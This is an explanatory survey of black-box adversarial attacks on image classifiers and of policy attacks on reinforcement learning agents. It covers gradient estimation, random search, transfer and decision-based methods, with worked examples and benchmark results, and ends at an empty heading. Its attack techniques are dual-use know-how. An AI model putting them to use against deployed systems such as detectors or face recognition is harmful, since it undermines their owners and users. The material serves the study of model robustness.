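# Black-box adversarial attacks and whether they strengthen policy attacks on reinforcement learning agents

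## What is a black-box attack, and what is a policy attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make a machine learning model fail, and how to prevent it. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings and has to find inputs that cause errors by observing only the model's outputs, or sometimes only its final decision. Most work on black-box attacks concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture.

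Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. In a policy attack, the attacker trains a second program to make the agent do badly, either by playing against it or by tampering with its inputs or actions. In both black-box and policy attacks, the model or agent under attack is called the victim, and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed during the attack.

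### Adversarial examples

In the best-known adversarial example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The pattern changed no value in the picture by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's numerical scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

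The altered picture is an adversarial example: an input that an attacker chooses to make a model err, usually a slightly changed version of an ordinary input. The change itself is the perturbation, written δ. To compute it, Goodfellow and his co-authors used the model's loss J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture x gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies it by a small number ε:

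δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the model's loss. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method's designers built it to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works, so a smaller perturbation may often be enough.

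Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when ε stays the same. They claimed that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

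Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 numbers. If every number changes by 0.007, the L-infinity norm is 0.007 and the L2 norm is about 2.7. Changing only one number in a hundred, by 0.07 each, gives the same L2 norm but ten times the L-infinity norm. So a success rate under one norm is weak evidence of the success rate under the other.

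The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Some attacks work within a fixed budget and are judged by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Others search for the smallest perturbation that works and are judged by its size.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. If f(x) is the model's answer and c(x) the correct label, an untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) = ŷ, where ŷ is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The targeted condition is stricter, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. To make the fast gradient sign method targeted, the attacker puts the target label into the loss and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it.

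### Four levels of access

The panda attack needed the model's gradient, which owners of deployed systems rarely share. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) classified attacks by the information they use, and their classification has held up well.

An attacker who can compute a network's gradients has white-box access. One backward pass through the network shows which way to change each pixel to cause harm. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those that assume full knowledge of the system, and says they are mainly used to test against a worst-case adversary.

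In a score-based attack, the attacker can't see the model's gradients but can see its confidence scores, the probabilities it assigns to each label. The attacker can estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the two scores. Each input sent and answer received is one query. For the picture above, this naive method needs 301,056 queries to estimate a single gradient, two for each pixel value. Much of the research on score-based attacks is about getting a usable estimate with fewer queries.

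Sometimes the victim returns only its decision, such as "match" or "no match" from a face recognition system. Changing one pixel slightly then almost always leaves the answer the same, so the attacker has no slope to measure. A decision-based (or hard-label) attack can instead find points on the boundary where the answer flips and move along it. For example, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an input that already gets the wrong answer and moves it step by step towards the original.

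An attacker who cannot query the victim at all can train or download a substitute model for the same task. With full access to the substitute, the attacker uses its gradients to compute an adversarial example, then sends that example to the victim. This is called a transfer attack. It can work because different models often misclassify the same adversarial examples, but the attacker has no chance to correct a miss. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who has to get past a detector without being able to test against it.

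"Black-box" is a loose term because it covers every kind of access described here except access to the gradients. Some attacks also fall between categories. NIST uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters, and many attackers combine a substitute model with queries to the target.

In principle, more access cannot hurt an attacker, but published attacks with more access do not always perform better. Suya and colleagues built an attack that outperformed earlier ones on victims that return scores for only their top few labels. It still did worse than existing attacks that use only the top label, which those scores also reveal. They attribute this to how little work had gone into the top-few setting. A comparison between two attacks can therefore reflect the effort put into developing each one as much as the access each one has.

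### Agents, rewards and games

Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction per input, a reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what comes next. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary for attacks on such agents.

At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars on a road. The agent receives an observation of that state, perhaps a camera image, which may leave things out. It takes an action, such as steering left. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number for how well it is doing. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

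return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

Adversarial examples work against agents in almost the same way as against classifiers, because a policy that takes images as input is a similar neural network. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed this on four Atari games. Agents trained with each of three algorithms were vulnerable when the attacker had access to the gradients.

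The harm in attacking a classifier is the wrong label itself, whereas a wrong action by an agent matters because of the states it leads to, so the natural measure of damage is lost return. An attack could change many of the agent's decisions and barely reduce its return if those decisions had little effect on what happened next. Changing a single action just before a collision could make the agent fail the episode.

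If another agent shares the environment, the usual model is a two-player Markov game. The players share one set of states, but each has its own actions and reward. The probability of each next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent that maximises its own return also minimises the victim's.

### Three ways to attack a trained agent

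An attacker can change the victim's observations. For a driving agent, the road stays the same, but the attacker perturbs the camera image that reaches the policy. According to the survey, this affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's decision.

An attacker can also change the victim's actions before they take effect. For example, the policy works as intended and outputs a steering angle, but the car turns by a slightly different one. Schott and colleagues group this with other changes to the environment's dynamics, such as moving nearby vehicles.

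Both of these attacks require access to the system's sensor feed or controls. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, argued that real attackers usually lack this access. Other drivers and pedestrians can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but cannot rewrite someone else's orders. Such attackers can still act in the same environment as the victim, as another participant. In experiments with simulated humanoid robots, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that won by moving so that the victim's ordinary observations led it into bad actions.

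An attacker who acts as another player needs no perturbation budget, because they are already limited to what a player can physically do. This kind of attack also stretches the idea of an adversarial example, because the attacker doesn't alter an existing input. Gleave and his co-authors used a broad definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

An attacker can use a trained policy in all three places. Papers use the term "adversarial policy" for all of them, although they require the attacker to control different things. Here, policy attacks are divided into two kinds. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to defeat one particular victim by acting in the environment they share. A *perturbation policy* is a trained policy that outputs a change to the victim's observations or actions, or chooses when to change them and towards what.

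### Adversarial policies are usually black-box already

In most published work, adversarial policies are already black-box attacks, so the two are usually not separate tools to combine.

An attacker can train a policy attack without the victim's weights or gradients because the victim's policy is fixed, which makes it part of the attacker's environment. The attacker chooses an action, the victim responds, the state changes and the attacker receives a reward. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve by playing many times. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker unlimited access to the victim's actions but no access to the inside of its network. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, describe this as the conventional approach and compare it to searching a classifier's inputs for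 failures without gradients.

The label "black-box" is informative for perturbation attacks on agents, since many of these attacks compute gradients through the victim's network. But it covers different kinds of access, so it still needs checking. In the Atari study, the black-box attacker had the training environment but not the victim's network, as someone preparing a transfer attack would. The humanoid robot attacker, also called black-box, could watch the victim act without limit.

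The narrower, more useful question is whether methods for attacking classifiers add anything to an adversarial policy that has already learned to beat its victim. Those methods include ways to perturb inputs and ways to extract information from queries, and an adversarial policy normally uses neither. It learns only from situations that come up in play, while a query attack can submit inputs the attacker made up.

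### What would count as a boost

A boost here means more damage to the victim with the same access and interaction budget, because giving the attacker more of either can always make an attack look stronger. Damage means lost return or, in a game with a winner, lost games. Access is what the attacker can see and change. The interaction budget is the number of times the attacker gets a response from the victim, during play or through a separate query.

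Casper and colleagues give a clear example of an attacker doing more damage because it had more access to the victim. In a simulated football game, their best attackers could read the victim's internal activations, and after 5 million timesteps of training they did as well as a black-box attacker did after 50 million. Because the two attackers had different information, the result shows how much access to the activations helps, but not whether a better method could have helped the black-box attacker.

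Attacks should be compared under equal access because unequal access can make a new attack look better than it is. Suya and colleagues found papers on classifiers that compared a new attack with older ones run under tighter restrictions. When they let one of those older attacks use substitute models too, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

The amount of interaction is easy to equalise. If an attacker trains an opponent for 20 million timesteps and uses 5 million more queries to search for perturbations, the fair comparison is an opponent trained for 25 million timesteps. Access is harder to equalise because an ordinary opponent cannot alter the victim's observations. An opponent that also perturbs the victim's camera image may well do more damage, but some of the extra damage could come from having that access rather than from using it skilfully. A better test compares it with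 an opponent that adds random noise within the same perturbation budget.

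## How do attacks use a model's confidence scores or a substitute model?

An attacker who can see the victim's confidence scores can measure how close the victim is to making a mistake. A common measure is

L(x) = (highest score for any wrong label) − (score for the correct label)

L is negative while the victim model classifies the input correctly, and an untargeted attack succeeds once L rises above zero. For a targeted attack, L is the target label's score minus the highest score for any other label. The hard part is finding changes to the input that raise L without using too many queries.

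### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used finite differences, the method of raising and lowering one value at a time. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. For a small change h to the input's i-th value, the estimated slope of L is:

ĝᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is the direction that changes only the i-th value. Chen and his co-authors set h to 0.0001. They subtracted the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all its confidence to one label.

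Suppose a classifier takes only two numbers as input. At the attacker's starting point L is −0.5, and nearby it follows L = −0.5 + 0.4a − 0.2b, where a and b are the changes to the two numbers. The attacker doesn't know this formula. Raising or lowering the first number by h = 0.01 gives L = −0.496 or −0.504, so the slope is 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.4. Doing the same to the second number gives −0.502 or −0.498, a slope of −0.2. After these four queries the attacker has the whole gradient, (0.4, −0.2). Raising the first number by 0.05 and lowering the second by 0.05 increases L to −0.47.

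The number of queries needed to estimate a full gradient therefore grows in direct proportion to the number of input values. The image classifier Inception v3 takes pictures with 268,203 values, so each gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the slopes for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, changing those values before picking another 128. On Inception v3, they also cut the number of values to adjust to 3,072 by searching for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it to fit the picture. With up to 1,500 rounds per picture, or 384,000 queries at two per slope, the attack made Inception v3 mislabel 88.9% of 150 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. In one targeted attack, chosen to be difficult, they needed about 3.9 million queries to find the first perturbation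 that got a bagel labeled "grand piano".

### Estimating it along random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws n patterns of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, with every entry taken from a normal distribution. For each pattern the attacker queries the victim twice, once with a little of the pattern added to the picture and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two answers shows how steeply L rises along that pattern. Weighting each pattern by its slope and averaging gives the estimate:

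ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The small number σ sets how much noise the attacker adds. Ilyas and his co-authors used the target label's score in place of L. They then moved each pixel value by a fixed step in the direction of the estimate's sign, as in the fast gradient sign method, and clipped any change that exceeded the perturbation budget.

In the two-number example, let the first random direction be (1, 0.5) and σ be 0.01. The two queries return −0.497 and −0.503, so the slope is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.3 · (1, 0.5) = (0.3, 0.15). The second entry has the wrong sign, but raising both numbers by 0.05 still increases L to −0.49, so two queries are enough to make some progress. A second direction, (−0.5, 1.5), has a slope of −0.5 and gives the estimate (0.25, −0.75). The average of the two estimates is (0.275, −0.3), which has the right signs but the wrong proportions.

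Four queries would have given the exact gradient by finite differences, so random directions save no queries in two dimensions. They help in high dimensions because the attacker can use a very poor estimate. With n random directions and d input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n / (n + d)), where 1 means perfect alignment. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 directions, for each estimate. For Inception v3 that gives a cosine of about 0.01, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. To keep the cosine constant, n must grow in proportion to d, so this method also needs many queries for large images.

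The attack works because the attacker takes many of these poor steps and the errors partly cancel. Ilyas and colleagues got the classifier to give the chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, pooling all the directions from 231 steps into one estimate would give a cosine of about 0.15 with the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, but they didn't run the two side by side, because ZOO minimises the L2 norm and theirs limits the L-infinity norm.

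Attackers can also save queries by searching fewer dimensions. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that the number of queries needed depends on the size of the space the attacker searches, which can have far fewer dimensions than the image. Several attacks use only smooth, low-frequency patterns or blocks of identical pixels. This restriction loses little because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

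### Random search with squares

The attacker can also use random search, which needs no gradient. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if L rises. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) made this simple method competitive in *Square Attack* by choosing the random changes well.

The L-infinity version begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full budget ε. At every later step, the attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the change everywhere inside it to either +ε or −ε. The attacker then uses one query to check whether L has risen. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, which for a picture 224 pixels wide goes from about 50 pixels a side to 3 after 8,000 steps. The search stops as soon as the victim makes a mistake.

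The square shape matters because most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the picture. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different shapes on the classifier ResNet-50, attacks using squares needed 73 queries on average, compared with 93 for rectangles and 339 for the same number of pixels scattered at random.

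They also compared the attack with earlier score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per picture and change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly 13 steps in an 8-bit image file, compared with one step in the panda attack. Bandits is a later gradient-estimation attack from Ilyas's group, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. The table gives each attack's untargeted success rate, followed by the average number of queries in its successful attacks.

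| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 | 98.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 471 | 99.9%, 129 | 99.7%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100.0%, 73 | 100.0%, 31 |

On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 11,550 queries reported by Ilyas and colleagues, whose attack aimed for one particular wrong label. The numbers also come from old networks with no defenses.

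Random search can also get around gradient masking, in which a defence makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the network's errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that gradient-based attacks were known to struggle against. With an L2 budget of 2.0, a white-box gradient attack restarted 100 times left 59.8% of the answers correct, while the Square Attack left 16.7%. The Square Attack changes the image in large steps, so misleading local gradients do little to stop it. A model that withstands a white-box attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a black-box one.

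### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the victim. Some attackers train the substitute on inputs labelled by querying the victim. They usually compute the perturbation with many small steps of the fast gradient sign method.

The attack can fail if the two models' gradients point in different directions. In the two-number example, an attacker using a substitute with a gradient of (−0.1, −0.3) would lower both numbers. This would reduce the victim's L from −0.5 to −0.51, and an attacker with no queries couldn't detect the drop.

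Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with attacks transferred from substitute models trained on the victim model's outputs. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One of the transfer attacks used Carlini and Wagner's white-box method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
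|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Transfer, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Transfer, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

Transfer attacks did much worse, especially when the attacker wanted a particular label. The fast gradient sign attack could change every pixel value by 0.4, which is a very large change, and still failed on most digits. But the attacker built the substitutes from only 150 pictures, expanded with synthetic ones. An attacker who can download a model trained on the victim's own dataset is in a better position than the attacker in this test.

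*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studied that better-equipped attacker by measuring transfer between every pair of 12 ImageNet classifiers, which came from four architectural families and were all trained on the same data. Perturbations transferred fairly well within a family. Transfer between families was uneven, and architectural similarity didn't explain the differences. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and Swin, a transformer, were highly vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples. Transfer was more successful between models that are fooled by similar perturbations, but measuring that similarity requires access to the victim, so an attacker who has no queries can't use it.

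Differences in training reduced transfer more. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples to make it resist them. Transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models was generally very low in both directions, even when the architecture was the same. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of different spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine detail in a picture. If the substitute doesn't use the detail that the victim relies on, the attacker computes the wrong perturbation.

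Too many optimisation steps can also make the attack less effective, because the perturbation may fit peculiarities of the substitute that the victim lacks. Attackers reduce this overfitting by randomly resizing the picture at each step or by attacking several substitutes together. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also helps. But Zheng and her co-authors found that several momentum-based attacks did best after 10 steps and got worse with more.

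### Using the substitute to guide queries

An attacker who has a substitute model and can also query the victim can use the substitute's gradient as a prior, a first guess to check against the victim, rather than rely on the substitute alone.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a recent version. Their attack sees only the victim's decisions, but the guiding step carries over to scores. Let p be the substitute's gradient scaled to length 1, and let v be a direction of length 1 estimated from random queries and at right angles to p. The attacker measures the slope of the victim's L along each and combines them:

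ĝ = (slope along p) · p + (slope along v) · v

If the attacker has several substitutes, each one adds a term of its own.

Suppose the substitute in the two-number example points along (0.8, −0.6). The victim's slope in that direction is 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.44, which takes two queries to measure. Multiplying the direction by this slope gives a first term of (0.352, −0.264), which is close to the true gradient, (0.4, −0.2). If the substitute is useless, the measured slope is near zero, so the first term nearly vanishes and the attacker has wasted two queries.

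Even a mediocre substitute model is useful when the images are large. If it supplies a direction whose cosine with the victim's gradient is only 0.1, an attacker using random directions on Inception v3 would need about 2,700 of them, or 5,400 queries, to match it, by the formula given earlier.

### How the methods compare

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented 29 query attacks, 16 of them score-based, and 30 transfer attacks in one codebase and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against several architectures. In the main ImageNet tests of query attacks, the victim was ResNet-50 and attackers could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. Attackers could make 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack and 100,000 in a targeted one, because most targeted attacks never succeeded with 10,000.

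The score-based attacks that also used substitute models performed best. MCG was the best overall, followed closely by PRGF, which uses the substitute's gradient as a prior. Among the attacks without a substitute, the Square Attack was the best random search method and SignHunter was the best gradient estimator.

The perturbation budget mattered at least as much as the method. At 32/255, the random-direction estimator of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 79% of pictures, and every other score-based attack succeeded on all of them. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%, reached by both MCG and the Square Attack, so MCG's substitute gave no visible advantage there. That 31% may include pictures the model mislabeled before any attack, because Zheng and colleagues count any final label other than the true one as a success, and ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

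The benchmark's transfer tests measured average untargeted success over 17 ImageNet victim models at a budget of 0.03. The best combination of two attacks reached 78.5%, using five substitute models at once. Those five are also among the 17 victims, so the attacker had full access to almost a third of the victims. If the attack always succeeded on those, its success rate on the other 12 was about 70%. The transfer and query tests also used different images and victims, so the benchmark reliably ranks attacks of the same type but can't reliably rank transfer attacks against query attacks.

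Hybrid attacks need the fewest queries, but query counts don't include the resources needed to train the substitute model. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that training one for ImageNet takes substantial resources. An attacker also needs suitable training data, which the benchmark assumes is available. The Square Attack's results are more relevant to an attacker who has neither a substitute model nor the data to train one.

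## How do attacks work when only the model's decision is visible?

L measures how close the victim is to a mistake. When the victim returns only a label, the attacker learns whether L is above or below zero, but not by how much. The inputs where L is exactly zero form the decision boundary. A small change can flip the label only near this boundary, so decision-based attacks find it first and make most of their queries there.

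### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a picture that the victim already labels the way the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, the attacker generates random noise images until the victim labels one differently from the original picture. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts from any picture that the victim gives the target label. The starting picture looks nothing like the original, so the attacker has to bring it closer while keeping a label that the attacker wants.

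Each step has two parts:

1. The attacker makes a small random change, then adjusts the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This is the orthogonal step, a sideways move on a sphere centred on the original. One query checks whether the victim is still wrong.
2. If it is, the attacker moves slightly towards the original and queries again. The attacker keeps the new picture if the victim is still wrong, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

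The attacker adjusts the length of the orthogonal step according to how often it succeeds. Over a short distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways moves should land on the side where the victim is wrong. If far fewer than half do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens them. If about half or more succeed, the attacker lengthens them. The attacker also shortens the step towards the original when that step fails too often. The attack ends when the step towards the original has shrunk almost to zero, because no small move then brings the picture any closer. The end point can depend on chance, as ten runs on one photograph finished at two different perturbations of similar size.

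Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures. One of the white-box attacks, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model. The table gives the median squared L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the number of pixel values, in units of 10⁻⁷. Smaller values are better for the attacker.

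| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| DeepFool | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Using labels alone, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack on all three networks, though DeepFool's were even smaller. The reported numbers are so small that pixel values probably run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the ResNet-50 perturbation typically changes each value by 0.0003. This is about a twelfth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the image in that format could erase much of the perturbation.

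The attack needs many queries. On ResNet-50, it made about 1.2 million forward passes, or queries, per picture, averaged over 20 pictures. DeepFool made 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack made 16,000 of each. The 1.2 million queries were made by running the attack until the perturbation stopped shrinking, but an attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries turned a picture of a Dalmatian into what a person would see as a tiger cat, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

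### Finding which way the boundary faces

In the Boundary Attack, a failed move uses up a query and leaves the attacker in the same place. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to use the failures as well. Let z be a point on the boundary, and let φ be +1 when the victim is wrong and −1 when it is right. The attacker draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, queries the victim a small distance σ along each, and averages:

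v = (1/B) · Σᵢ φ(z + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

The attack averages the directions after reversing those that don't lead to a wrong answer, so every term points to the side where the victim is wrong. The components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves an estimate of the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. At the boundary, the normal is also the direction of L's gradient.

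In the two-number classifier from the previous section, L = −0.5 + 0.4a − 0.2b, and the point a = 1, b = −0.5 is on the boundary. Suppose the attacker steps from this point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The victim is right after the second step and wrong after the other three. Reversing the second direction and averaging all four gives (0.6, −0.2). The true gradient is (0.4, −0.2), and the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.99. The attacker still doesn't know how steep L is, but needs only the gradient's direction.

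At this stage, an attacker without scores can estimate the gradient about as well with the same number of queries. If the boundary is flat near z and the input has N values, B yes-or-no answers give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about √(B / (B + πN/2)). For an image with 150,528 values, 1,000 answers give a cosine of about 0.065. The random-direction method for scores uses two queries per direction, so 1,000 queries give about 0.058. A decision-based attack needs more queries overall mainly because it has to reach the boundary and return to it after every move.

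HopSkipJump repeats three operations. The attacker first estimates the normal to the decision boundary. Next, the attacker moves along it into the region where the victim is wrong, trying shorter steps if a long one fails. Finally, the attacker runs a binary search on the line back to the original input, testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary, to find a new boundary point that should be closer to the original. To keep the perturbation's L-infinity norm small, the attacker moves along the signs of the estimated normal instead.

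Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that if z is exactly on the boundary and L's gradient changes smoothly near it, the expected value of the estimate approaches the true gradient's direction as σ shrinks to zero. This result doesn't limit the random error from a finite number of queries. They also proved that the steps converge to a point where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. That proof assumes that the attacker has the true gradient, that the victim has only two labels, and that the gradient never vanishes on the boundary. Even then, the point may not be the nearest one on the boundary.

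### Measuring the distance along a direction

The attacker can also turn yes-or-no answers into a number. Starting at the original picture x, the attacker moves in a direction d until the victim's answer changes:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r · d/‖d‖) ≠ y

Here y is the correct label and ‖d‖ is the length of d, so g(d) is the distance to the boundary along d. The OPT attack, by Cheng, Le and colleagues, searches for the direction with the smallest g. In the two-number example, g is 1.25 along (1, 0) and 6.25 along (0.6, 0.8). Its smallest value is about 1.12, along the gradient direction (2, −1). Moving along (0, 1) only lowers L, so the ray never reaches the boundary and g is infinite.

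Unlike the label, g usually changes gradually as d changes, so the attacker can estimate its gradient by the methods used for scores. But each measurement of g requires a binary search, which takes ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting interval. One gradient estimate needs g along many directions. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that decision-based attacks of that time typically needed more than 20,000 queries for one adversarial example.

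Sign-OPT avoids most of the binary searches. Once the attacker has measured g(d), it can check whether a slightly different direction is better with a single query at the distance g(d) along the new direction. If the victim is wrong there, the boundary along the new direction is no further away. The attacker tests about 200 random changes to d in this way, adds them up with signs given by the answers, and uses the sum to turn d in a direction that shortens the distance. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that this took 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

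### Searching over signs

Attackers often work under an L-infinity budget, but these methods were mainly designed for the L2 norm. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) builds on an earlier finding that the best L-infinity perturbations usually change every pixel value by the full budget, up or down. It therefore restricts the search to directions d whose entries are all +1 or −1, so adding r · d to a picture changes every value by exactly r.

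A picture with N values has 2^N such directions, far too many to test. The attacker instead starts with every sign positive and flips blocks of signs, first all of them, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. After each flip, the attacker queries the victim once at the current best radius. If the victim answers correctly, the new direction can't be better, so the attacker drops it. Otherwise, the attacker runs a binary search for the new, smaller radius.

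Suppose a picture has four pixels, all with the value 0.5, and the victim follows

L = −0.2 + 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.5c₄

where c₁ to c₄ are the changes to the pixels. The attacker doesn't know this formula, but has found that raising all four pixels reaches the boundary at r = 0.5. In the next round the attacker flips each half of the signs:

| Query | Signs | Radius | L | Victim's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
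| 1 | − − + + | 0.5 | −0.8 | right |
| 2 | + + − − | 0.5 | 0.4 | wrong |
| 3 | + + − − | 0.25 | 0.1 | wrong |
| 4 | + + − − | 0.125 | −0.05 | right |
| 5 | + + − − | 0.1875 | 0.025 | wrong |
| 6 | + + − − | 0.15625 | −0.0125 | right |

The first query rules out flipping the left half. The second shows that flipping the right half is better, and the last four are the binary search. After six queries the attacker has cut the radius from 0.5 to 0.1875. The exact boundary is at 0.167.

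Flipping pixels 3 and 4 together helped because the gain from pixel 4 was larger than the loss from pixel 3. In the next round, the attacker flips one pixel at a time and finds that turning pixel 3 back to + reduces the distance to the boundary to 0.143. Chen and Gu proved that, given enough queries, the single-pixel version of the search ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, though flipping several pixels at once might still lead to a better one.

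In *ADBA* (2024), Wang, Zuo and colleagues removed most of the remaining binary searches. Their attacker compares two directions by querying both at the same radius, without needing to know exactly where the boundary lies along either. If the victim is wrong along only one, that direction is better. If the victim is wrong along both, the attacker reduces the radius until the two results differ or a step limit is reached. If the victim is right along both, the attacker keeps the current direction.

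In the four-pixel example, ADBA picks + + − − after two queries instead of six, but not knowing the exact radius can lead to a bad choice later. If the attacker next flips pixels 1 and 2 separately, still at r = 0.5, only the second flip makes the victim wrong. As *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the update rule, the attacker then switches to + − − −, even though the boundary in that direction is at 0.333, twice as far away as in + + − −.

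### Starting in a better direction

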